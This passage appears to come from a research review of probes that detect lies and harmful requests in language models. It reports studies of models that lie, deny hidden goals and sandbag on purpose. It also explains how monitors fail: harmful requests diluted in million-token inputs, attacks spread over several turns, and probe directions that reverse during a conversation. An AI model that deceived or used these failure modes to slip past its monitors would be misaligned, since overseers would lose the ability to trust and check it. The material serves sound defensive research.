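| Whether it knew how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The new probes read activations after a follow-up question, so the difference is not due to refitting alone. But the transferred probe's 0.13 is still far below chance. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. The reversal could also come from a shortcut in the probe. Safety training encourages models to deny dangerous knowledge, so a probe that detects obedience instead of honesty would get these cases backwards.

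### Honesty or obedience?

Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this shortcut. They gave three models 15 characters to play, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant and incorrectly in character. This left 8,916 responses, on which they evaluated eight linear probes from earlier work.

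In the first test, each true answer followed the ordinary system prompt and each false one followed the character's prompt. Most probes did well, but the prompt alone was enough to tell which answers were true. In the second test, the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt. The true answer was now the unlikely one, and it went against the instruction to stay in character.

A third test separated truth from instruction-following more clearly. The model had to put the answer to a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while the incorrect answer, "[11]", followed it. These are the AUROCs for several of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

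| What the probe's training contrasted | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after lies or honest answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
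| Honest and dishonest replies in DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Truth, including cases where it meant disobeying | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The bottom row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data included questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. The data contained both right and wrong answers to these questions, labelled only by whether they were true, so the probe's perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising. Its result on the test with characters is more informative because the training data contained no characters. A probe of the same design trained without the added questions scored 0.885 on that test.

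The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so pairing a prompt with an answer the model wouldn't have given doesn't by itself explain the drop on the second test. Obedience isn't the only shortcut either, because on Gemma 4 31B the same kind of probe was nearly perfect on the brackets test and on two other tests for possible shortcuts, yet scored 0.171 with the shared character prompt. The new probe also did poorly in some cases, such as a wizard from the *Harry Potter* universe, for which its AUROC on Gemma 3 27B was only 0.693.

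### Lies that nobody asked for

A developer who monitors a model in public use mainly worries about spontaneous lies, which nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these with instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B. The system prompt told the model to deceive in one set of scenarios and only gave it a reason to in the other. Probes trained on spontaneous lies reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at best 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies.

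The gap was wider when the probes had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The average directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication (an angle of about 59°) and 0.44 for omission (about 64°), compared with 0.01 by chance. The directions for the two settings are therefore only partly aligned.

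Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, which would force a probe to learn something more general. The difference in labelling is another possible explanation, because a language model judged the spontaneous responses while the instruction determined the label for the others. The experiment used only one model and artificial scenarios, so it can't separate these explanations.

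A high average score can hide this gap. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to decide which training responses needed expensive review. The probes had an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one, but at the threshold used, they flagged only 9% and 2% of the spontaneous lies, respectively.

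The two results are compatible because almost all the lies in the test were instructed. In the smaller model, 271 of 2,979 were spontaneous, and in the larger one 122 of 2,928. When both kinds of lie are compared with the same truthful responses, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = p · A(spontaneous) + (1 − p) · A(instructed)

Here p is the share of lies that were spontaneous and A is the AUROC for each kind of lie. For the larger model, p is about 0.042. A detector with perfect performance on instructed lies and chance performance on spontaneous ones would score 0.042 × 0.5 + 0.958 × 1 ≈ 0.98, which matches the reported figure. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 0.95, slightly above the reported 0.94.

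Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues exposed the problem by separating instructed lies from spontaneous ones and comparing each lie with a truthful response to the same scenario. The lie scored higher at least 90% of the time when it was instructed, but between 53% and 72% of the time when it was spontaneous, depending on the model and the training data. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a similar problem with detectors based on a model's confidence. An AUROC pooled over different prompts partly measures which prompt produced the response.

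The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many misled through omissions, euphemisms or selective framing. In one scenario, a religious leader asked how safely a logistics system had handled donations, and an audit had found that explosives had passed through it undetected. The response labelled deceptive disclosed this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector's scores for the two differed by less than 0.01. The label may be wrong in a case like that. But a few printed examples can't show how many of the misses were mislabelled, and a deceptive model may well tell subtle lies rather than blatant ones.

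*AgentDecept* (2026) reports the more familiar problem of a probe missing deception when its threshold is strict. A probe for falsified claims by software agents reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when false positives on neutral turns were limited to 2%, and only 18.9% when they were limited to 1%. A change of dataset can also make false alarms the main problem. When Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained a detector on MASK and set it to catch 99% of DolusChat lies, it wrongly flagged about half the truthful responses from the 8-billion-parameter model.

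### Training on more, and more varied, lies

One response to these failures is to train on better data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply under eight changes of writing style. When the training data included some of those styles, mean AUROC on the styles left out was 0.979 and 0.983 for the two model sizes tested. This shows that probes can be trained to work across writing styles, but not that they can detect a new kind of lie. Kumar's probes still transferred poorly between deception datasets, and using the same layer for both datasets did not solve the problem.

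Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues made a much larger attempt with FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 families, including ordinary conversations, deception games and software agents' work. In many transcripts, an assistant first tells the truth or lies, then answers a question about whether it was truthful. That answer may also be true or false, so "Yes, I was honest" appears as both an honest statement and a lie. The team balanced the labels and controlled for conversation length.

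The researchers trained four kinds of probe, from averaged linear probes to small transformers that read many layers and tokens. The main tests involved agents that had secretly received a second task the user hadn't asked for. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of such tasks, slightly higher than the 0.977 and 0.976 reached by the best language models that read the agents' actions.

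The lead was larger at a strict threshold. With a 1% false positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than the language model Kimi K3 did. But the researchers set each threshold using the test data, so these results don't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would work. They also used a more specific question on the second collection, because vaguer ones had caused false alarms. The researchers instructed the agents to do the side tasks, but the instruction alone was a less useful clue because steps before an agent began its side task counted as honest.

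Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are a better test of transfer. Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive topics, and all four kinds of probe detected these with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that a judge rated as almost certainly truthful or almost certainly deceptive, so it left out the subtle cases on which the DolusChat detectors had failed. FIBS also defines its target as statements the model believes to be false, which excludes true but misleading statements.

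The results were more uneven for models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Cooney and colleagues had found that detectors generally caught prompted lies better in more capable models, but that every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on lies instilled by training. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested seven of those models and one of their own. Their probes reached AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics. A simpler score, based on how likely the model was to admit lying when asked, had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the probes' 0.908.

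The researchers trained one model themselves, giving it a hidden goal of steering business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. When the model falsely denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a 2% false positive rate. It caught only 2% of the denials made to free users, for whom the model had been trained to behave normally. The researchers suggest that the model's "free" persona may not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe correctly reflected that persona's beliefs, but an auditor would have learned little from that result about what the model does for business customers.

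### No single direction, or too little variety?

The poor transfer has two main explanations. Different kinds of deception may not share a direction in the activations, in which case a linear probe can't cover them all, however good its training data. Or they may share one, but narrow training data may lead the probe to rely on obedience, style or the wording of the prompt instead.

The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues supports the second explanation, because it was still linear, yet changing its training data greatly improved its results with unfamiliar characters. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* provides similar evidence, using a method that splits activations into components and keeps those that a language model rates as likely to transfer. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best available selection of components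 on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance.

Other results suggest that training on varied lies may not be enough to detect new kinds. Moustafa and colleagues found that training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was never the best of their five options. Anthropic collected lies that models had produced in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to detect them. AUROC was 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out of training. The limits of linear probes don't explain that drop, since fine-tuning can change the whole model.

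Kumar rejects the idea of a single deception direction because one dimension gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered the signal. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, according to a summary of the paper, the dimensions were principal components. These are the directions along which activations vary most, and they may not be the ones that best separate lies from honest answers. Kumar's ordinary linear probes also read a single direction each, and they were nearly perfect on clean data. The transfer failures are better evidence against a single deception direction, since they suggest that the best direction differs between datasets.

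FIBS doesn't settle the question either, because it tested the effect of adding more examples but not more kinds of lie. Its probes kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, but training sets of every size drew equally on the same 28 families. Performance also depended on the probe's architecture. On agents running Kimi K3, the averaged linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, while the two designs that combined information across tokens and layers reached 0.98.

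A more decisive experiment would keep the number of training examples fixed, vary how many kinds of lie they cover, and test on kinds left out of training. Honest and deceptive answers would follow the same prompts, and the researchers would verify the model's beliefs separately. If one linear probe trained on every kind could not distinguish honest from deceptive answers, but a separate linear probe for each kind could, there would be no common direction at that layer. If the joint probe could distinguish them, and results on the omitted kinds improved with variety, narrow training data would be the better explanation for poor transfer. If the joint probe worked but results on the omitted kinds stayed poor, a developer would need examples of each kind of lie before being able to detect it.

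## Does a probe still work on very long inputs?

A probe trained on short inputs can miss almost every harmful request in very long ones, even when its scores for individual tokens are still useful. The probe must combine its token scores into one classification, and a text of a million tokens has a million scores. A rule for combining scores that works well on a paragraph may miss a short harmful passage in a long text because the other tokens outweigh it, or may raise a false alarm because one harmless token happened to score high.

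### Turning token scores into one verdict

Researchers call this step pooling. Let s₁ to sₙ be the scores of an input's n tokens, each computed as w·h + b. The common pooling rules are:

| Rule | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sₜ |
| Maximum | the largest sₜ |
| Moving average | the largest Eₜ, where Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of T consecutive scores |
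| Attention weighting | Σ aₜsₜ / Σ aₜ, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) |

In the moving average, α sets how quickly old scores lose weight. In attention weighting, q is a second list of learned weights that determines how much each token counts. A developer can also use only one token, usually the last.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a probe with the mean but used it with the moving average (α = 0.5), because mean probes did worse on long inputs, where dangerous content might be a tiny fraction of the text. The moving average also suits a probe that runs while a model writes because, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) notes, it needs only one stored number between tokens.

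### Why the mean misses and the maximum overreacts

Suppose that a harmful request contains 50 tokens that score +4, that all other tokens score −1, and that the probe raises a flag above 0. If there are 50 other tokens, the mean is

(50 × 4 − 50 × 1) / 100 = +1.5

and the probe flags the request. If a user pastes the same request into a document with 99,950 other tokens, the mean is

(50 × 4 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000 = −0.9975

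and the probe lets it through. A harmless document of the same length would score −1, so the request has raised the mean by only 0.0025. A lower threshold would catch it in this tidy example, but real harmless documents probably differ from one another by much more than that.

Attention weighting lets a probe work on longer inputs, but the probe still fails when the input is long enough. If each harmful token counts 100 times as much as each harmless one, the short input scores +3.95, but the long one still scores −0.76. The ratio would have to be about 500 to bring the long input's score above 0. Training on short inputs does little to push a probe towards such a ratio, since a much smaller one already separates the classes.

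The maximum is +4 for both inputs, so length can't dilute it. Its weakness is harmless text. If each harmless token independently has a probability p of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake on each token, its chance of making at least one is 0.1% over 1,000 tokens and 59% over 900,000. These figures assume that each token's score is independent. Neighbouring tokens' scores aren't, so the exact figures would differ, but a longer text still gives the probe more chances to make a mistake.

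Lengthening the window of a rolling mean makes it less sensitive to single-token spikes but dilutes harmful passages shorter than the window. With a ten-token window, a lone token at +4 among tokens at −1 gives an average of −0.5, which raises no flag, while ten harmful tokens in a row at +4 give an average of +4. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 is more sensitive to single tokens, and the same lone token raises it to +1.5.

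### A test with nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on inputs near the limit of what Gemini 2.5 Flash could accept. Their cyberattack probes read activations from the model's middle layer. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were single short prompts. For the long tests, they surrounded a request with code from software repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the harmful ones in a similar way, with the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They excluded long attacks whose requests were in the training data, and they set every threshold using short prompts.

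MultiMax, the "sum of maxima" rule in the table, scores each token in several learned ways, takes the highest token score for each, and adds those scores together. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best.

| Classifier | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
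|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention weighting | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention weighting in training, sum of maxima in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Sum of maxima | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Sum of maxima, 20 ways of scoring | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum of rolling attention-weighted means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
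| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention weighting, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

All the probes except the first two pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so the table doesn't compare pooling rules alone. Two pairs of rows come close to such a comparison, because the training was the same and only the pooling rule used afterwards changed. Replacing the mean with the moving average cut the linear probe's misses on long prompts from 99.13% to 1.73%. Replacing attention weighting with the sum of maxima cut them from 87.88% to zero. Evidently the original pooling rules had lost a signal that was still present in the token scores. Both replacements also caused many more false alarms, as expected from the arithmetic.

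In the paper's results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the harmful ones, which is the pattern dilution produces. These results contradict the paper's text, which says that attention weighting flags too many long prompts.

The rolling-means probe kept both errors low without any training on long prompts. The AlphaEvolve probe did about as well, though the comparison slightly favours it. Its weights were trained on short prompts, but the search for its design scored candidates partly on long ones, according to an appendix.

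Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, giving a weighted error of 2.38% over all the tests, compared with 2.53% for the AlphaEvolve probe and 2.64% for the rolling-means probe. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory and had to move in and out during training. A developer comparing many designs would pay that cost for each one.

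These tests put one complete harmful request inside a large amount of harmless code, so they don't show how well the probes would work on a long document whose harmful purpose is clear only when distant passages are read together. A rule that checks for one suspicious stretch of ten tokens might do badly on such a document.

### Is it length or dilution?

A probe may also do worse on a long input because the model itself processes long texts less well. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated this effect from dilution. They tested language models trained to flag unsafe text, not probes. They placed short unsafe passages in neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of unsafe passages that the models caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage, the share fell only from 85% to 67.5%. This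 suggests that dilution caused most of the drop and length alone caused the rest.

Attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, showed a similar pattern. In the six models Chen and colleagues examined, the share of the deciding token's attention that went to the unsafe passage fell to between a fifth and a third of its original level. Removing the surrounding text raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping the same amount of randomly chosen surrounding text instead lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input helped only if the unsafe passage stayed in.

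This matters for probes too, because a probe that reads only the last token depends on the model to carry information there from the rest of the text. It also means that replacing a probe with a language model may not fix the problem. In the Gemini study, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of the long harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting long texts into chunks and checking each one. Like the maximum rule, this prevents dilution but gives a harmless text more chances to trigger a false alarm.

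### No pooling rule suits every task

The rules that do best on million-token prompts can be the wrong choice for shorter inputs. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests of probes for high-stakes conversations, no input was longer than 4,000 tokens, and the mean and attention weighting generally beat both the maximum and the maximum of rolling means. They suggest that this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. But dilution could still affect their attention probe, whose score dropped when a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

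False alarms from single words are a particular problem in biology and chemistry, where experts use the same terms as people with harmful aims. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to make probes less sensitive to such words. They averaged scores over windows of 16 tokens, then trained the probe on the average of the eight highest windows. They also penalised uneven scores within harmless examples. They report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate, compared with strong earlier probes that also worked token by token.

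The windows overlap, so one extreme token can still raise the scores of all eight. The penalty on uneven scores may therefore explain part of the method's performance. The exchanges in these tests averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the results don't show how often the method would raise false alarms on inputs hundreds of times longer.

### Conversations with several turns

A user can also hide a harmful request by spreading it over several messages. Kramár and colleagues tested this with synthetic conversations that began innocently or ambiguously and gradually became requests for help with an attack. They compared these with conversations about security that developed similarly but stayed harmless.

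| Classifier | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention weighting | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Maximum of rolling attention-weighted means | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 32.05% | 6.56% |
| Attention weighting, also trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 4.92% |
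| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the conversation | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The rolling-means probe missed only 3.03% of the long prompts but over a quarter of these conversations. Training on long prompts did not solve the problem either. One likely reason is that the request may be spread over several messages, so there may be no short stretch of text with a high score. The probes also had very few such conversations to learn from, as only 41 of the harmful training examples had several turns. Earlier messages can also change how the model represents later ones, and no pooling rule would correct that.

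The false alarm rates are imprecise. They are all multiples of about 1.64%, which implies that there were only 61 harmless conversations, so the difference between 3.28% and 6.56% is two conversations.

No probe was best on every test. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the harmful conversations, but it flagged too many harmless discussions of security to be usable on them. The attention probe rarely flagged harmless inputs but missed nearly all long attacks. An overall score can hide such a weakness. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, the attention probe ranked third of 15 classifiers, even though it then missed 92.21% of the long harmful prompts.

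### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade runs a classifier that takes little compute on every input and uses a more compute-intensive one only where needed. Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system accepts an input if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, flags it if the score is at or above τ₂, and uses a language model to classify anything in between.

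With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. This is possible because the probe and the language model make different mistakes. The lowest error came from sending somewhat more inputs to Flash, 8% according to the main text and about 3% according to an appendix. The advantage is uncertain because the error bars mostly overlap and the researchers found the best thresholds by trying many on the test data.

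Other cascades choose different cases to pass on. McKenzie and colleagues sent the inputs with scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. This often matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. Anthropic's system passes on exchanges that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that it used one-fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that read every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the added compute as about 1%, down from 23.7% for the company's earlier system.

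A cascade can correct a probe's mistake only if it passes the case to the language model. In the invented example, the mean probe gave the long harmful document −0.9975, almost the same score as a harmless one. A cascade that passed on only scores between −0.5 and +0.5 would accept the document without running the language model. Lowering τ₁ below −0.9975 would send nearly every long document to the language model and lose most of the compute savings. The first stage therefore needs a pooling rule that lets a short harmful passage raise a long document's score, even if this causes more false alarms, because the language model can correct false alarms but doesn't receive documents that the probe has scored as clearly harmless.

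## Can a direction change its meaning during a conversation?

A direction that separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation can rank false answers above true ones a few messages later, at least for questions about the topic under discussion. Lampinen and colleagues found this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They changed only the earlier conversation and kept the model, probe and questions the same. Their probe read only the one-word answer to each question, so the reversal was not caused by the dilution that affects probes on long inputs.

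### How the experiment measured a reversal

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand and made sure "Yes" was right as often as "No". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

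They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, whichever one Gemma would have chosen. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual. Then they put a conversation before the questions and applied the same probe after each turn, without refitting it. Most of the conversations came from other models, and the researchers replayed them as if Gemma had written the assistant's side.

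To summarise the results, they used a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the correct answer and a⁻ the incorrect one, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over all the questions in a set. The margin is positive if correct answers score higher on the whole, and negative if incorrect ones do. The table shows an invented example with two questions. The correct answer is "No" to "Can sound travel through a vacuum?" and "Yes" to "Is the Earth smaller than the sun?"

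| What happens | Sound: "No" minus "Yes" | Sun: "Yes" minus "No" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 2 − (−2) = 4 | 3 − (−1) = 4 | 8 |
| All scores rise by 5 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 |
| Scores for "Yes" rise by 5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 8 − (−1) = 9 | 8 |
| Correct and incorrect answers swap scores | −2 − 2 = −4 | −1 − 3 = −4 | −8 |

A uniform shift in the scores doesn't affect the margin, and neither does a bias towards "Yes" if the questions are balanced. A negative margin must therefore have another cause. But the margin can be positive even when the scores are reversed on individual questions, as the third row shows.

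### Opposite day

The first test used a short exchange in which a user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant then answers two questions wrongly, saying, for example, that all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. The gap between factual and non-factual answers shrank after the user's announcement and reversed after the two wrong answers. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed too. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

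One explanation is that the probe never learned factuality. In an ordinary conversation, the factual answer is also the one the model should give, so a probe could fit the training data by learning either one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still using the real facts as labels. They also looked for a layer where the new probe worked on held-out generic questions in every context they planned to test.

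### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The new probe still reversed in both of the main conversations. In one, taken from earlier published work, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres in the body according to some Indian traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but roughly unchanged for generic questions. The original probe, without the opposite-day examples, gave similar results.

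Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table gives the share it answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly, and the probe tended to score the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. A developer could not have relied on this probe to catch those falsehoods, and checking it on a few general facts mid-conversation would not have revealed the fault.

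The generic questions were stable partly because the researchers had used such questions to choose the layer. However, generic and topical questions differed in every layer where the probe could reliably recognise factual answers, starting about a third of the way through the model.

### What makes the answers swap sides

When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies, the topical questions reversed in much the same way, so replaying another model's words did not cause the reversal.

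The role the assistant plays seems to matter more. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. One extra exchange after the chakra conversation also changed the scores. The user told the model it was under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the model criticised them. The margin for chakra questions moved most of the way back, though not above zero. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

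Content presented as fiction had much less effect, as tests in which a user asked for a story and the assistant wrote one showed. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the scores. One about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the earlier conversations had. Unusual claims in the context are therefore not enough to produce a full reversal.

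Of the smaller Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion-parameter one showed a weaker effect and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little, perhaps because it makes less use of context. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so the researchers could not use it for the other tests.

Directions found without labels were also unreliable after a conversation. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction that gives consistent scores to the two answers to each question. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that reached at least 90% accuracy on generic questions with no conversation. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance on the topical questions, and sometimes even on the generic ones.

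### One steering vector with opposite effects

Conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. In an appendix, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction on the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No". With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No" to the same questions. Steering can also backfire on single prompts, but here only the earlier conversation differed. With the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation.

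For a small steering coefficient α, the effect on the model's preference for "Yes" is approximately

change in log-odds ≈ α(g·v)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No", and g lists how strongly the log-odds respond to each coordinate of the activation. The later layers combine this activation with information from earlier tokens, so g can depend on the conversation. If g·v changes sign, v has the opposite effect. The formula shows how a reversal could happen, but the experiment didn't measure g or establish why the chakra conversation changed it.

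Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed a model that does not allow such a reversal. They treat the examples in a prompt as evidence that the language model should behave in a certain way, such as answering like a narcissist. In slightly simplified notation, the log-odds of that behaviour are

log-odds = aα + b + γNᵏ

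Here N is the number of examples, b is the starting tendency, a is the strength of steering, and γ and k describe how quickly the evidence builds up. If b = −4, γ = 1 and k = ½, the behaviour reaches a probability of 50% after 16 examples without steering. It takes 4 examples if steering adds 2 to the log-odds, and 36 if steering subtracts 2. Behaviour can change quickly near 50%, because the probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds.

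Bigelow and his co-authors fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's answers with up to 128 examples in the prompt. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. In the formula, a is constant, so context can outweigh steering but can't reverse its effect. The chakra result is a counterexample, though the two experiments were quite different. Bigelow's team used prompts that repeated one kind of question with consistent answers, fitted averages over many prompts, and excluded very strong steering, where the pattern broke down.

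*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that as a model reads a story, its activations follow a path along a structured surface with few dimensions. The shape of that surface helps to predict the effect of steering. If conversations work similarly, a developer might be able to predict a reversal from the activation's position on the surface.

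### Changed belief, role-play or the wrong target?

Whether the conversation changed Gemma's beliefs depends partly on what "belief" means. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated views or actions after it has accumulated context, and by that standard Gemma's beliefs about chakras shifted. But Lampinen and colleagues argue against a deeper change in what the model knows, because the scores could swing with each turn of an argument and changed even when Gemma was processing a script. They think role-play better explains these changes, with the activations reflecting whatever part the model is playing at that moment.

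A third possibility is that the probe was never measuring truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this problem with a game in which a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer is always the prescribed one, so a probe trained only on these could be tracking either. With rivals the two are always opposites, which means that

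AUROC for the true answer + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on examples with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on examples with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds had 1.000. The near-zero score therefore did not mean that the true number had disappeared from the activations. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the number retained from the prompt.

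Adding opposite-day examples was a similar remedy, and it should have stopped the probe from tracking the answer the model had been told to give. It may have failed because the assistant says false things on opposite day as part of a game that both sides understand, whereas in the chakra conversation it appears to mean what it says. A probe for what the speaker believes could therefore handle opposite day correctly and still reverse on chakras. If that is what the probe learned, the direction kept its meaning throughout, and only the speaker's apparent view changed.

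The chakra questions are better evidence here than the consciousness questions, because whether a language model has experiences is disputed. "You" in a consciousness question might also refer to the character rather than the model, and the right answer could differ between the two.

### Does the score follow the character in other experiments?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested how far truth probes follow a character's beliefs and found that prompting caused only small changes. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They applied a truth probe to false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. For comparison, they also applied it to false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

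With a system prompt describing the character, Llama adopted the identity in every check. For all 15 characters, the claims that the character would have believed scored slightly higher than the others but stayed on the false side. Training on 300 in-character answers raised their scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After that training, Llama defended such claims only 14.2% of the time when challenged.

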